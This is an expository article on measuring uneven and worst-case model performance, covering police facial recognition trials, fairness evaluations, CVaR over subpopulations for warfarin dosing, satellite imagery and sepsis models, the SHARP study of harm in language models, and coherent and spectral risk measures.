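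Results for the same live system can vary greatly with the test sample. Essex Police used software from Corsight to compare passers-by with a watchlist. In a test by a laboratory, the hit rate was 89% overall, 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, and the difference was not significant. In a field trial by Cambridge University with paid actors, the hit rate at the same threshold was 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that Black participants in this trial were significantly more likely to be identified. People on a watchlist are more likely to be stopped if the system identifies them more accurately, so here the group with the highest hit rate bears the greater burden.

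Essex Police had earlier said that a threshold of 0.6 would keep false positives even across groups. That figure came from the laboratory's test of a different company's software.

Overall rates from live use can hide even more. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police's live system, with 2,067 of 2,077 alerts correct. That rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people scanned, so it would be the same if all ten false alerts had involved people from one ethnic group.

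### Unequal scores from the best possible predictor

A fair system can score differently on different groups, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They study predictors that give each person the true probability of an outcome, given the available information. No predictor with the same information can do better, but the average performance of such a predictor usually differs between groups if the outcome is more common in one group or one group has harder cases.

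One of their simulations contains two groups with different base rates, 50% and 10%. Call the outcome an illness and the available information a blood marker. In both groups the marker follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for ill people and on −1 for healthy people. By Bayes' theorem, a person with marker value $x$ from a group with base rate $\pi$ has the odds

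$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = 2x + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The most accurate rule predicts illness when these odds favour it, which means $x > 0$ in the first group and $x > 1.1$ in the second. The table gives the results for 1,000 people from each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 421 of 500 (84%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 79 of 500 (16%) | 16 of 900 (2%) |
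| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

The first group has lower accuracy, but the model finds a smaller share of the ill people in the second group. More data would not close either gap. Using the first group's cutoff for the second group would find 84 of its 100 ill people, but it would wrongly flag 143 healthy people instead of 16.

To find out what causes such a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" alongside the ordinary scores by group. The evaluator picks a variable $V$ that might explain the gap, such as the inputs, the true label or the predicted risk. Each person in the whole population then gets a weight proportional to $P(\text{group } a \mid V)$, so that $V$ has the same distribution as in group $a$. If $M_a$ is the weighted average score, the test statistic is

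$$T_a = \text{score in group } a - M_a.$$

A value near zero means that the distribution of $V$ accounts for the gap.

In the example, $V$ should be the predicted risk. In both groups, when the predicted risk is $r$, the rule is right with probability $r$ or $1-r$, whichever is larger. A group's accuracy therefore depends only on the share of its members at each level of risk, and $T_a$ is zero. The second group scores higher because more of its members are clear-cut cases. Controlling for the true label instead would leave a difference of a little over 1 point. The researchers advise choosing $V$ based on knowledge of how the data arose.

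They also tried the method on Californian census data. The inputs explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

A useless model can have a $T_a$ of zero. If the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in every group, a useless model that ignores group membership passes a check that controls for the inputs. The ordinary group scores are still needed to detect that the model is poor.

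### Samples that create or hide a gap

Weighting cannot correct a test set in which people's chance of being included is related to the outcome. In one of the simulations, the sample includes 80% of people without the outcome, 50% of people with it in one group, and 25% of people with it in the other.

Suppose that 20% of people in both groups are ill. In the sample, 13.5% of the first group and 7.2% of the second are ill, though the population has no such gap. If the true rates are instead 20% and 33%, 13.5% of each group in the sample is ill, which hides the real gap. A model trained on this second sample would underestimate the second group's risk by almost 20 points, and a test set collected in the same way would not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the evaluator needs explicit assumptions about how people came to be in the data.

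The police tests avoid some of these problems by design. The hit rate covers only people who are in the database, and the false positive rate only people who are not, so neither depends on how common the two cases are. Each group also has the same number of custody photographs, so no group has more potential lookalikes because it is larger. But the volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and they were not photographed at crime scenes. If poor images raise false positives more for one group than for another, a test on good photographs will miss that gap.

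## Warfarin dosing: the worst subpopulation of a given size

The police tests found the largest gap for Black women, and the gap was visible only because the laboratory had broken down the results by ethnicity and sex together. An evaluator can do this for two or three attributes, but with a dozen, most combinations contain too few people to score. A continuous attribute such as age also has no natural cut-off points. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) choose a minimum size, such as 5% of all patients, and estimate how badly a model does on the worst subpopulation at least that large, without a list of groups.

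Warfarin is a widely used blood thinner. The right dose can differ by a factor of 10 between patients, and doctors traditionally find it by trial and error. In one example, Li and colleagues took the best existing model for predicting the dose from genetic, clinical and demographic data and measured its squared error by age, by race and by both. The error varied far more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone.

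Invented numbers show how this can happen. Each cell gives the model's average loss for one combination and that combination's share of all patients.

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1 (30%) | 4 (20%) | 2.2 |
| Older | 3 (30%) | 1 (20%) | 2.2 |
| Both ages | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The model's loss is 4 for younger patients of race B and 1 for younger patients of race A, even though overall it does equally well for younger and older patients and almost equally well for both races.

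### Why the worst subpopulation is a tail average

Let $Z$ stand for the attributes that the evaluator has chosen, here age and race. The conditional risk $\mu(z)$ is the expected loss for patients with attributes $z$, which is the number in each cell above. Let $P$ be the distribution of $Z$ among all patients. A distribution $Q$ is a subpopulation with share $a$ if the whole population is a mixture of $Q$ and some remainder $Q'$:

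$$P = a\,Q + (1-a)\,Q'.$$

Li and colleagues admit every $Q$ whose share is at least $\alpha$ and define the worst-case subpopulation performance as

$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q:\,a \ge \alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu(Z)].$$

Such a subpopulation does not have to be describable in words. For example, all the younger patients of race B plus a random third of the older patients of race A would count as a subpopulation with a 30% share.

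This set contains infinitely many subpopulations, but the worst of them is easy to find:

1. The remainder $Q'$ cannot contain a negative number of patients, so $aQ$ is nowhere larger than $P$. A subpopulation can therefore multiply the weight of any kind of patient by at most $1/a$, which is at most $1/\alpha$.
2. Conversely, any reweighting that respects the cap of $1/\alpha$ is a subpopulation with share $\alpha$, because the patients left over, $(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$, form a valid distribution.
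3. The worst case is therefore the reweighting under this cap that gives the highest average risk. Moving weight from a low-risk patient to a high-risk one always raises the average, so the worst reweighting gives the full $1/\alpha$ to the patients with the highest conditional risk, until they make up a share $\alpha$, and nothing to anyone else.

The result is the average conditional risk over the worst share $\alpha$ of patients, which is the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$. The same argument works for individual test items. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) writes the CVaR of $n$ losses as the highest weighted average in which no item has a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$. For the worst 20% of 1,000 items, no item can count for more than 1/200 of the result. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form,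 a worst case over all reweightings whose ratio to the original distribution is capped. CVaR is thus a distributionally robust measure, like the worst-group loss of Sagawa and colleagues, but its test populations are defined by size instead of by a list of groups.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimization formula, applied to the conditional risk, finds the value without any search over subpopulations:

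$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For the worst 40% of patients in the example, the expression in braces takes these values:

| $\eta$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

At $\eta = 3$, only the 20% of patients with a risk of 4 exceed the threshold, each by 1, so the value is 3 + 0.2/0.4 = 3.5. This matches the average risk of the worst 40%, which consists of those patients and another 20% with a risk of 3. In general, a small increase in $\eta$ raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when the share of patients above $\eta$ is $\alpha$, so the best $\eta$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the conditional risk.

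### Choosing the size, or choosing the limit

The evaluator still has to choose $\alpha$, and Li and colleagues suggest setting it to the population share of a group for which the model must work well. For example, if a warfarin model has to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, $\alpha$ can be the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% in their data. A low $W_{0.05}$ then means that the model performs well on that group and on every other subpopulation at least as large.

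An evaluator who has no particular group in mind can instead set the highest acceptable loss, $\bar\ell$, and look for the smallest share at which the worst case stays within it:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\}.$$

Li and colleagues call this a certificate of robustness. In the example, $W_\alpha$ is 4 for the worst 20%, 3.5 for the worst 40%, 3 for the worst 60% and 2.2 for everyone. With a limit of 3, $\alpha^*$ is 60%. Every subpopulation with at least 60% of the patients is within the limit, but the worst one with 59% is not. A smaller $\alpha^*$ is better, because only subpopulations smaller than $\alpha^*$ can exceed the limit. Here, those include some with a majority of the patients.

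Li and colleagues also combine several sizes by averaging $W_\alpha$ over different values of $\alpha$, with weights that reflect how much each size matters to the evaluator. The result is a spectral risk measure. In the example, equal weights on the worst 20% and on the whole population give (4 + 2.2)/2 = 3.1.

### Why the evaluator has to choose attributes

Taking the CVaR of the losses on single patients or items, without choosing attributes, is the extreme case of Li and colleagues' definition, in which $Z$ contains the whole input and the correct answer. It is the most conservative choice, but with right-or-wrong scores it again gives only the error rate divided by $\alpha$, as Zhai and colleagues prove. If a model is wrong on 8% of items and $\alpha$ is 20%, the reweighting can multiply the weight of those items by at most 5, so the CVaR is 0.4.

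Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They consider all test populations within a fixed statistical distance of the training data, for a broad family of distances called f-divergences. Every mistake has the same loss, so the worst population is the one that puts as much weight as possible on the mistakes, and that amount depends only on how many mistakes there are. Models therefore rank the same on worst-case error as on average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Choosing training settings by worst-case error then selects those with the lowest average error.

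Training usually relies on a graded loss, because right-or-wrong scores are hard to optimize, but Hu and colleagues find that this doesn't solve the problem. They show that, for a classifier with two classes, training against the worst population is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without necessarily reducing its errors on a shifted population. This may be one reason training on CVaR did worse on average than ordinary training in SubpopBench. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the losses used in classification and to too broad a set of populations, and they propose restricting the set by assumptions about how the data can change.

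Conditioning on attributes is one such restriction. Suppose again that a model is wrong on 8% of items and $\alpha$ is 20%, and let $Z$ be age. If the error rate is 8% at every age, $W_\alpha$ is 8%. If it is 24% for the oldest fifth of patients and 4% for everyone else, the average is still 8% but $W_\alpha$ is 24%. The single-item CVaR is 40% in both cases. $W_\alpha$ reaches this upper limit when the attributes predict the mistakes as well as possible.

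Adding attributes to $Z$, like dividing groups more finely, can make the worst case worse but never better. The evaluator should include attributes whose distribution might change in use, or across which the model should perform equally well. If $Z$ includes too much, the tail fills up with cases that happened to go badly, the same problem that arises with single items. Leaving out an attribute has the same effect as leaving a group off a list.

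Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse without using attributes by letting the model choose at random. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every item. Any one of them used alone is always wrong on 10% of items, so its CVaR for the worst 10% is 1. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction is also 90% accurate on average, but no item has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR is 0.2. The random choice leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged and only keeps them from always falling on the same people.

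### Estimating a risk that nobody observes

An evaluator can observe the error for one patient, but not the expected error for all patients like that one. If the attributes are continuous, there may be no two patients alike, so simple group averages can't estimate the expected error. Li and colleagues therefore estimate $W_\alpha$ in two stages.

In the first stage, they train a separate model $\hat\mu$ to predict the loss from the attributes. Any machine learning method will do. In the second, they put its predictions for other patients into the minimization formula. This "plug-in" estimate is biased if $\hat\mu$ is inaccurate, so they add a correction. Let $\hat q$ be the estimated $1-\alpha$ quantile of the predicted risks. Over the $n$ patients in the second stage, the full estimate is

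$$\hat W_\alpha = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big),$$

where $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ for patients whose predicted risk is at least $\hat q$ and 0 for the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients and $\alpha$ is 5%. The first term is the average predicted loss of the 50 patients with the highest predictions, say 4.0. If exactly those 50 are above $\hat q$, the second term is their average actual loss minus their average predicted loss. If their actual losses average 5.1, the second term is 1.1 and the estimate is 5.1, which is the average actual loss of the 50 patients with the highest losses predicted by the first model.

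The patients used for scoring must be different from those used to train $\hat\mu$. Otherwise, a chance error in a patient's data could raise both the predicted and the observed loss for that patient. Li and colleagues split the data into several parts, use each part in turn for scoring and the others for training, and average the results. They prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if $\hat\mu$ improves more slowly with more data. This also lets them calculate a confidence interval.

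The correction adjusts the scores of the chosen patients but does not change which patients are chosen. If $\hat\mu$ ranks patients badly, the 50 it picks will on average have lower losses than the true worst 50, and the model under test will look safer than it is. A favourable $W_\alpha$ may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the first stage failed to find the patients on whom it does worst. Li and colleagues observed one form of this problem in their experiments, where $\hat\mu$ underestimated the largest losses.

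One simulation reversed the labels for the 5% of points with the highest values of one feature. The true average loss over the worst 30% was 0.647, and estimates from samples of between 1,000 and 256,000 points approached this value as the samples grew.

### Results for warfarin and satellite images

The warfarin data cover 4,788 patients. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model predicts the dose at least as well on average as more complicated models. To test whether this also holds in the tail, Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression (which penalizes large coefficients), random forests and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). The outcome was the square root of the dose, and $Z$ contained all the recorded features.

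The linear model closely matched the other three at every subpopulation size down to the worst 5%, which supports choosing it for its simplicity. But all four models had much higher loss on small subpopulations than their average loss, up to six times as high, so the comparison doesn't show that any of them is safe for patients in those groups.

The second experiment used the satellite images of land use from WILDS. Models trained on the older images lose accuracy on later ones, most of all in Africa. As with warfarin, error rates looked similar across years and across regions but varied widely across combinations of the two. Li and colleagues compared three networks pretrained on ImageNet photos with one based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. They used the older validation images to estimate $W_\alpha$ for cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much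 probability a model gives to the right answer. The table shows average results on the validation images and on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Older images: accuracy / loss | Later images: accuracy / loss | Later images, Africa: accuracy / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% / 2.78 | 56% / 2.84 | 38% / 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% / 2.78 | 53% / 3.50 | 33% / 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk | 59% / 2.44 | 51% / 2.94 | 31% / 4.46 |
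| DPN-68 | 61% / 2.75 | 53% / 3.55 | 31% / 5.61 |

The second DenseNet was trained with an extra penalty meant to make it rely on features that work in every setting. It had the lowest average loss on the older images, so a developer going by average loss would have picked it. The CLIP-based model had the best estimated worst case, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ became smaller, and it also did best on the later images. The estimates used only the older images.

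The worst case again depended on which attributes were in $Z$. It was milder with only region and year than with all the metadata (location, cloud cover, region and year). Adding the correct land-use category made it much worse for every model, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others.

The comparison depends on an unusual adjustment to the CLIP-based model, whose average loss was 1.6, well below the others' 2.4 to 2.8. Li and colleagues rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched the highest among the others, so that the average would not give it an advantage. Rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the tail of the loss. A further comparison, of two other CLIP-based models with older networks of similar accuracy and average loss, shows why this matters.

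| Model | Accuracy, older images | Average loss, older images | Loss on the worst 10% | Accuracy, later images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, first version | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP-based, second version | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

A model that gave each of the 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 62$, or 4.13, on every image. It would be useless, but its loss on the worst 10% would be lower than that of ResNet-18 or VGG-11. Less confident predictions can therefore lower tail cross-entropy without being more accurate, which may explain part of the CLIP-based models' advantage. It can't explain all of it, because those models were also 3 to 5 points more accurate on the later images than the networks they matched on the older ones. Li and colleagues leave a thorough study of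 right-or-wrong loss to future work because its discrete values make $\mu$ harder to estimate.

### Letting only one thing change

The worst 5% of patients may differ from the rest in many ways at once. A hospital might only want to know what would happen if its doctors ordered more blood tests for the same patients. For such questions, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into immutable ones, whose distribution has to stay the same, and mutable ones, whose distribution may change for given values of the immutable ones. They then look for the worst subpopulation of a given size that leaves the immutable variables as they were. (They write $1-\alpha$ for the size that this section calls $\alpha$.)

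If $M$ stands for the mutable variables and $C$ for the immutable ones, the worst case is

$$R_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(C) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(M,C)-\eta(C)\big)_+\Big].$$

The single threshold $\eta$ becomes a function $\eta(C)$, the level exceeded by the worst share $\alpha$ of patients with the same $C$. In the invented example, the worst 20% overall are the younger patients of race B, with a loss of 4. If the age mix must stay the same, the worst 20% of younger patients have a loss of 4 and the worst 20% of older patients have a loss of 3, for an average of 3.5.

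Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this on a program that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, 2.1% of them with sepsis, and they held back 10,000 patients for evaluation. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and for 23% at a second one with similar patients. The worst subpopulation with an ordering rate of 23% made up 39% of the sample. The program's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for that subpopulation and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

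This is a more direct check than a simulation, but it covers only one pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's test-ordering rate to know which size to compare. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a disease as rare as sepsis was here. The more useful finding is that test orders and sepsis were less closely correlated in the smaller worst-case subpopulations, which suggests that the program does worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively.

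Neither method can test a model on situations missing from the data, because reweighting only changes how often the recorded situations occur. Subbaswamy and colleagues note, for example, that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

### The dispute over the two estimators

Subbaswamy and colleagues also predict the losses first and then correct for errors in the predictions. If nothing has to stay fixed, their formula is almost the same as Li and colleagues', except that they estimate the threshold $\eta$ on separate data and insert it, while Li and colleagues minimize over $\eta$ on the scoring data.

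Li and colleagues object that the threshold is then a second estimated quantity that needs its own correction. They write that the rival estimator "does not appear debiased" and that the proof contains important errors, including applying a theorem about optimization to a quantity that involves no optimization. Subbaswamy and colleagues' paper predates this criticism. It came out at about the same time as an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, which used the plug-in estimate with no correction term.

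A simple example suggests that the threshold matters less than the objection implies. Suppose the conditional risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 20%. The correct threshold is then 0.8, and the worst case is 0.9. A threshold of 0.75 gives 0.906, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold changes the result by only 0.006. The change is small because the formula is flat around its minimum, which occurs at the correct threshold. A wrong threshold in this first part of the estimate can therefore only raise the result, which would make the model look slightly worse than it is.

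This calculation doesn't show that the published proof is sound, and it assumes a smooth distribution of risk. When risk takes only a few distinct values, the curve has corners and a misplaced threshold causes a larger error. For discrete mutable variables, Subbaswamy and colleagues add a little random noise to the predicted risks, which introduces a small bias. Li and colleagues' simulation tests only their own method, so it does not show how much the two estimates would differ in practice.

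## Harm in language models: averaging the worst 5% of prompts

The warfarin data recorded each patient's age, race and medical details, but someone testing a language model for harmful answers usually has only a list of prompts and no information about who would send them. Harm comes in degrees, so the evaluator can still grade every answer and average the worst grades. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) did this for 11 models from 2024 and 2025.

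### From an answer to one number

The researchers used 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, some of them from BBQ, a set of questions written to expose stereotypes. Each model answered each prompt once. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) then acted as judges and graded every answer without the name of the model that wrote it. The grades become one number per prompt as follows:

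1. Each judge answers yes-or-no questions and gives severity scores from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each judge, they combine these into four scores: bias, fairness (unequal treatment of groups within the answer), ethics, and epistemic unreliability (unsound claims). In the bias score, severity counts for 65% and the number of kinds of bias for 35%.
3. For each kind of harm, they combine the three judges' scores $x_1, x_2, x_3$ into $h = 0.2\,\ln\big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_j e^{x_j/0.2}\big)$, which lies between the average and the highest score.
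4. They combine the four kinds of harm into a log-risk, $L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln(1-h_i)$, with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm to keep it finite.

Suppose the four scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If they were probabilities of independent failures, the chance of no failure would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168. The chance of at least one, which Abhishek and colleagues call any-harm, would be 0.832, and the log-risk is −ln 0.168 = 1.78. They stress that the scores are not real probabilities of harm and that they use the results only to compare models.

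They define four summaries of a model's 901 log-risks: the mean, the volatility (standard deviation), the 95% quantile and the CVaR (the mean of the worst 5%). Their tables give only the mean and the CVaR for each model.

### Similar means came with similar tails

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk, worst 5% (95% interval) | CVaR of any-harm, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 0.772 |
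| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 0.995 |
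| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 0.998 |

The abstract of *SHARP* states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility. The table does not support the claim about tail exposure. Among pairs of models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in CVaR is 13%, between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's.

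The mean and the CVaR also rank the models almost identically. Only one of the 55 pairs of models changes order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but an 8% higher CVaR, and the intervals for the two CVaRs overlap. Abhishek and colleagues cite gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a "decision flip", but these two rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs, −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero.

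The tail shows how concentrated the harm is. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk but only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. A developer could see most of what the judges objected to in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by reading its 46 worst answers, but Llama 3.1 405B's harm is spread over many more prompts.

The CVaR can also be split by kind of harm, because the log-risk is a sum over four kinds. Over the worst prompts, bias contributes 44% of the log-risk for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable claims contribute the most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. Financial analysts divide a portfolio's risk among its holdings in a similar way, and *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) proposes a general method for doing so.

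### The graders, the formula and the prompts

Errors by an automated grader matter more for a tail average than for an overall mean, because a wrongly high score can put an answer among the worst 5%. Step 3 increases this risk by giving more weight to the harshest judge. If two judges give an answer 0 and the third gives 0.9, the combined score is 0.68, compared with an average of 0.3. The researchers chose this rule so that averaging would not hide one judge's warning, but it also lets one judge's mistake raise the score.

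Abhishek and colleagues checked how much the results depend on each judge. Leaving out GPT-5.1 did not change the models' order by CVaR, while leaving out either of the other two swapped three of the 55 pairs of models. The judges' scores agreed less on individual prompts. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings, averaged between 0.46 and 0.70 depending on the pair of judges and the kind of harm. These checks can't detect an error that all three judges share, and the study has no human grades for comparison. Two of the judges are also among the models tested, and one of them had the lowest risk.

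The compounding formula can count one fault several times. An answer that relies on a stereotype may score 0.5 on each of bias, fairness, ethics and reliability, giving a log-risk of 2.77, which is higher than the 2.30 for an answer that scores 0.9 for bias and 0 for everything else. Across all prompts, the average correlation between the four scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model.

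Within the worst 5% of prompts, these correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.48, which the researchers take as support for the formula. But selecting prompts by their total is enough to lower the correlations, because a prompt with a high total and a low score for bias must have a high score for something else.

The last difficulty is the prompt set, which Abhishek and colleagues describe as mostly English and Western. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines the tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts together, so changing the prompts changes the tail. In *SHARP*, the choice of prompt accounts for 26% of the variation in log-risk and the choice of model for 14%.

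Suppose that 1% of real requests resemble these prompts and the rest carry no risk. The worst 5% of requests would then include all of the sensitive ones, and the CVaR would be one fifth of their mean log-risk. The models would rank by their means, which would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet back ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published CVaR therefore describes only the worst 5% of a difficult test. A model may also get a low CVaR by refusing to answer, since the score does not measure usefulness.

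### Why not use the quantile?

*SHARP* uses CVaR, rather than the 95% quantile, as its main measure. The quantile does not reflect how bad the losses beyond it are, as the ten losses in the first section showed, and it can rise when risks are pooled.

The two kinds of translation error in the first section are an example. The CVaR of the worst 5% was 8 for each kind and 10 for the two combined, which is below the sum of 16. The 95% quantile was 0 for each kind but 10 for the two combined.

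*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* describes how banks compute separate quantiles for branches and trading desks. The bank's overall quantile can exceed the sum of these figures. Similarly, when several teams each test a model for one kind of harm, the model's overall harm quantile can exceed the sum of the teams' quantiles.

A measure that avoids such results is called coherent. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, lists four axioms, which for losses amount to the following:

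- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Sub-additivity: the risk of two things together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the risk by ten.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.

The quantile fails only one of the four coherence axioms, subadditivity, but Acerbi and Tasche consider that enough to disqualify it as a risk measure. CVaR satisfies all four. According to Tasche, it is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls below the quantile.

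*SHARP* defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that this definition can fail to be coherent when losses are tied. The difference from averaging exactly the worst 5% is negligible here, because the tail contains 5.1% of the prompts.

For graded harm, quantiles have an advantage over CVaR because they depend only on the order of the losses. Any rescaling that keeps this order leaves a quantile comparison of models unchanged, but it can change a CVaR comparison. Any-harm and log-risk put a model's answers in the same order, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower CVaR than Qwen3 on log-risk (3.87 against 3.90) and a higher one on any-harm (0.971 against 0.967). These differences are well within the margin of error, but they show that the choice of scale can decide a comparison. Abhishek and colleagues call both scores meaningful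 as rankings, but a tail average also requires the distance between 2 and 3 to mean the same as the distance between 7 and 8.

### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives every loss in the tail the same weight and every other loss none. Acerbi generalizes it to any set of weights that never decrease as losses get worse. With the losses in order from worst to best, a spectral risk measure is

$$M_\phi = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_k\,\ell_{(k)}, \qquad \phi_1 \ge \phi_2 \ge \dots \ge \phi_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_k = 1.$$

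He proves that a weighted average of ordered losses is coherent if and only if the weights meet these conditions. The mean weights every loss by $1/n$. CVaR weights each of the worst $\alpha n$ losses by $1/(\alpha n)$. The quantile puts all its weight on one loss and none on the worse ones, which breaks the first condition.

The table applies four sets of weights to the ten losses from the first section.

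| Loss | 0 (four items) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Linearly rising weights | 16% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 17% | 19% | 3.30 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 7.00 |
| 80% quantile | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

In the second row, the weights rise in equal steps from 1% for the best item to 19% for the worst. The result is (9 + 11 + 26 + 30 + 102 + 152)/100 = 3.30, between the mean and the CVaR. This is the expected loss of the worse of two items drawn at random, with replacement, from the ten.

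A model with a loss of 2.1 on every item scores 2.1 under any of these weightings. It is worse than the uneven model on the mean and better under the linear weights. The two models tie when the mean gets 98% of the weight and the CVaR gets 2%, so any larger weight on the CVaR favors the model with constant loss.

### Who should set the weights?

Acerbi writes that any weights meeting his conditions represent a legitimate attitude to risk, and that there is no natural choice in finance. *Spectral Risk Measures* (Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar, 2011) shows that these conditions do not guarantee sensible behaviour. The paper derives weights from utility functions, formulas economists use to describe how strongly a person dislikes risk.

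One formula, with a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, gives the worst tenth of losses a total weight of $0.1^\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ is supposed to mean a greater dislike of risk, but this weight falls from 20% at $\gamma$ = 0.7 to 13% at $\gamma$ = 0.9. The weights still meet all of Acerbi's conditions. An exponential formula behaves better, and gives the ten losses a score of 5.2 when its parameter is 5. Dowd and colleagues found little published guidance on which formula to use and advise choosing one that suits the problem.

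In Acerbi's setting, an investor weights losses that she will bear herself, whereas a developer testing a chatbot weights harm that falls mostly on other people. Abhishek and colleagues partly recognise this by calling their coefficients stakeholder preferences that an institution could adjust, although they set the values themselves. They also suggest excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a limit, whatever its mean. A limit of 4 would admit five of the 11 models, but the intervals for three of those five extend above 4. Someone therefore has to decide both the limit and how certain a pass must be.

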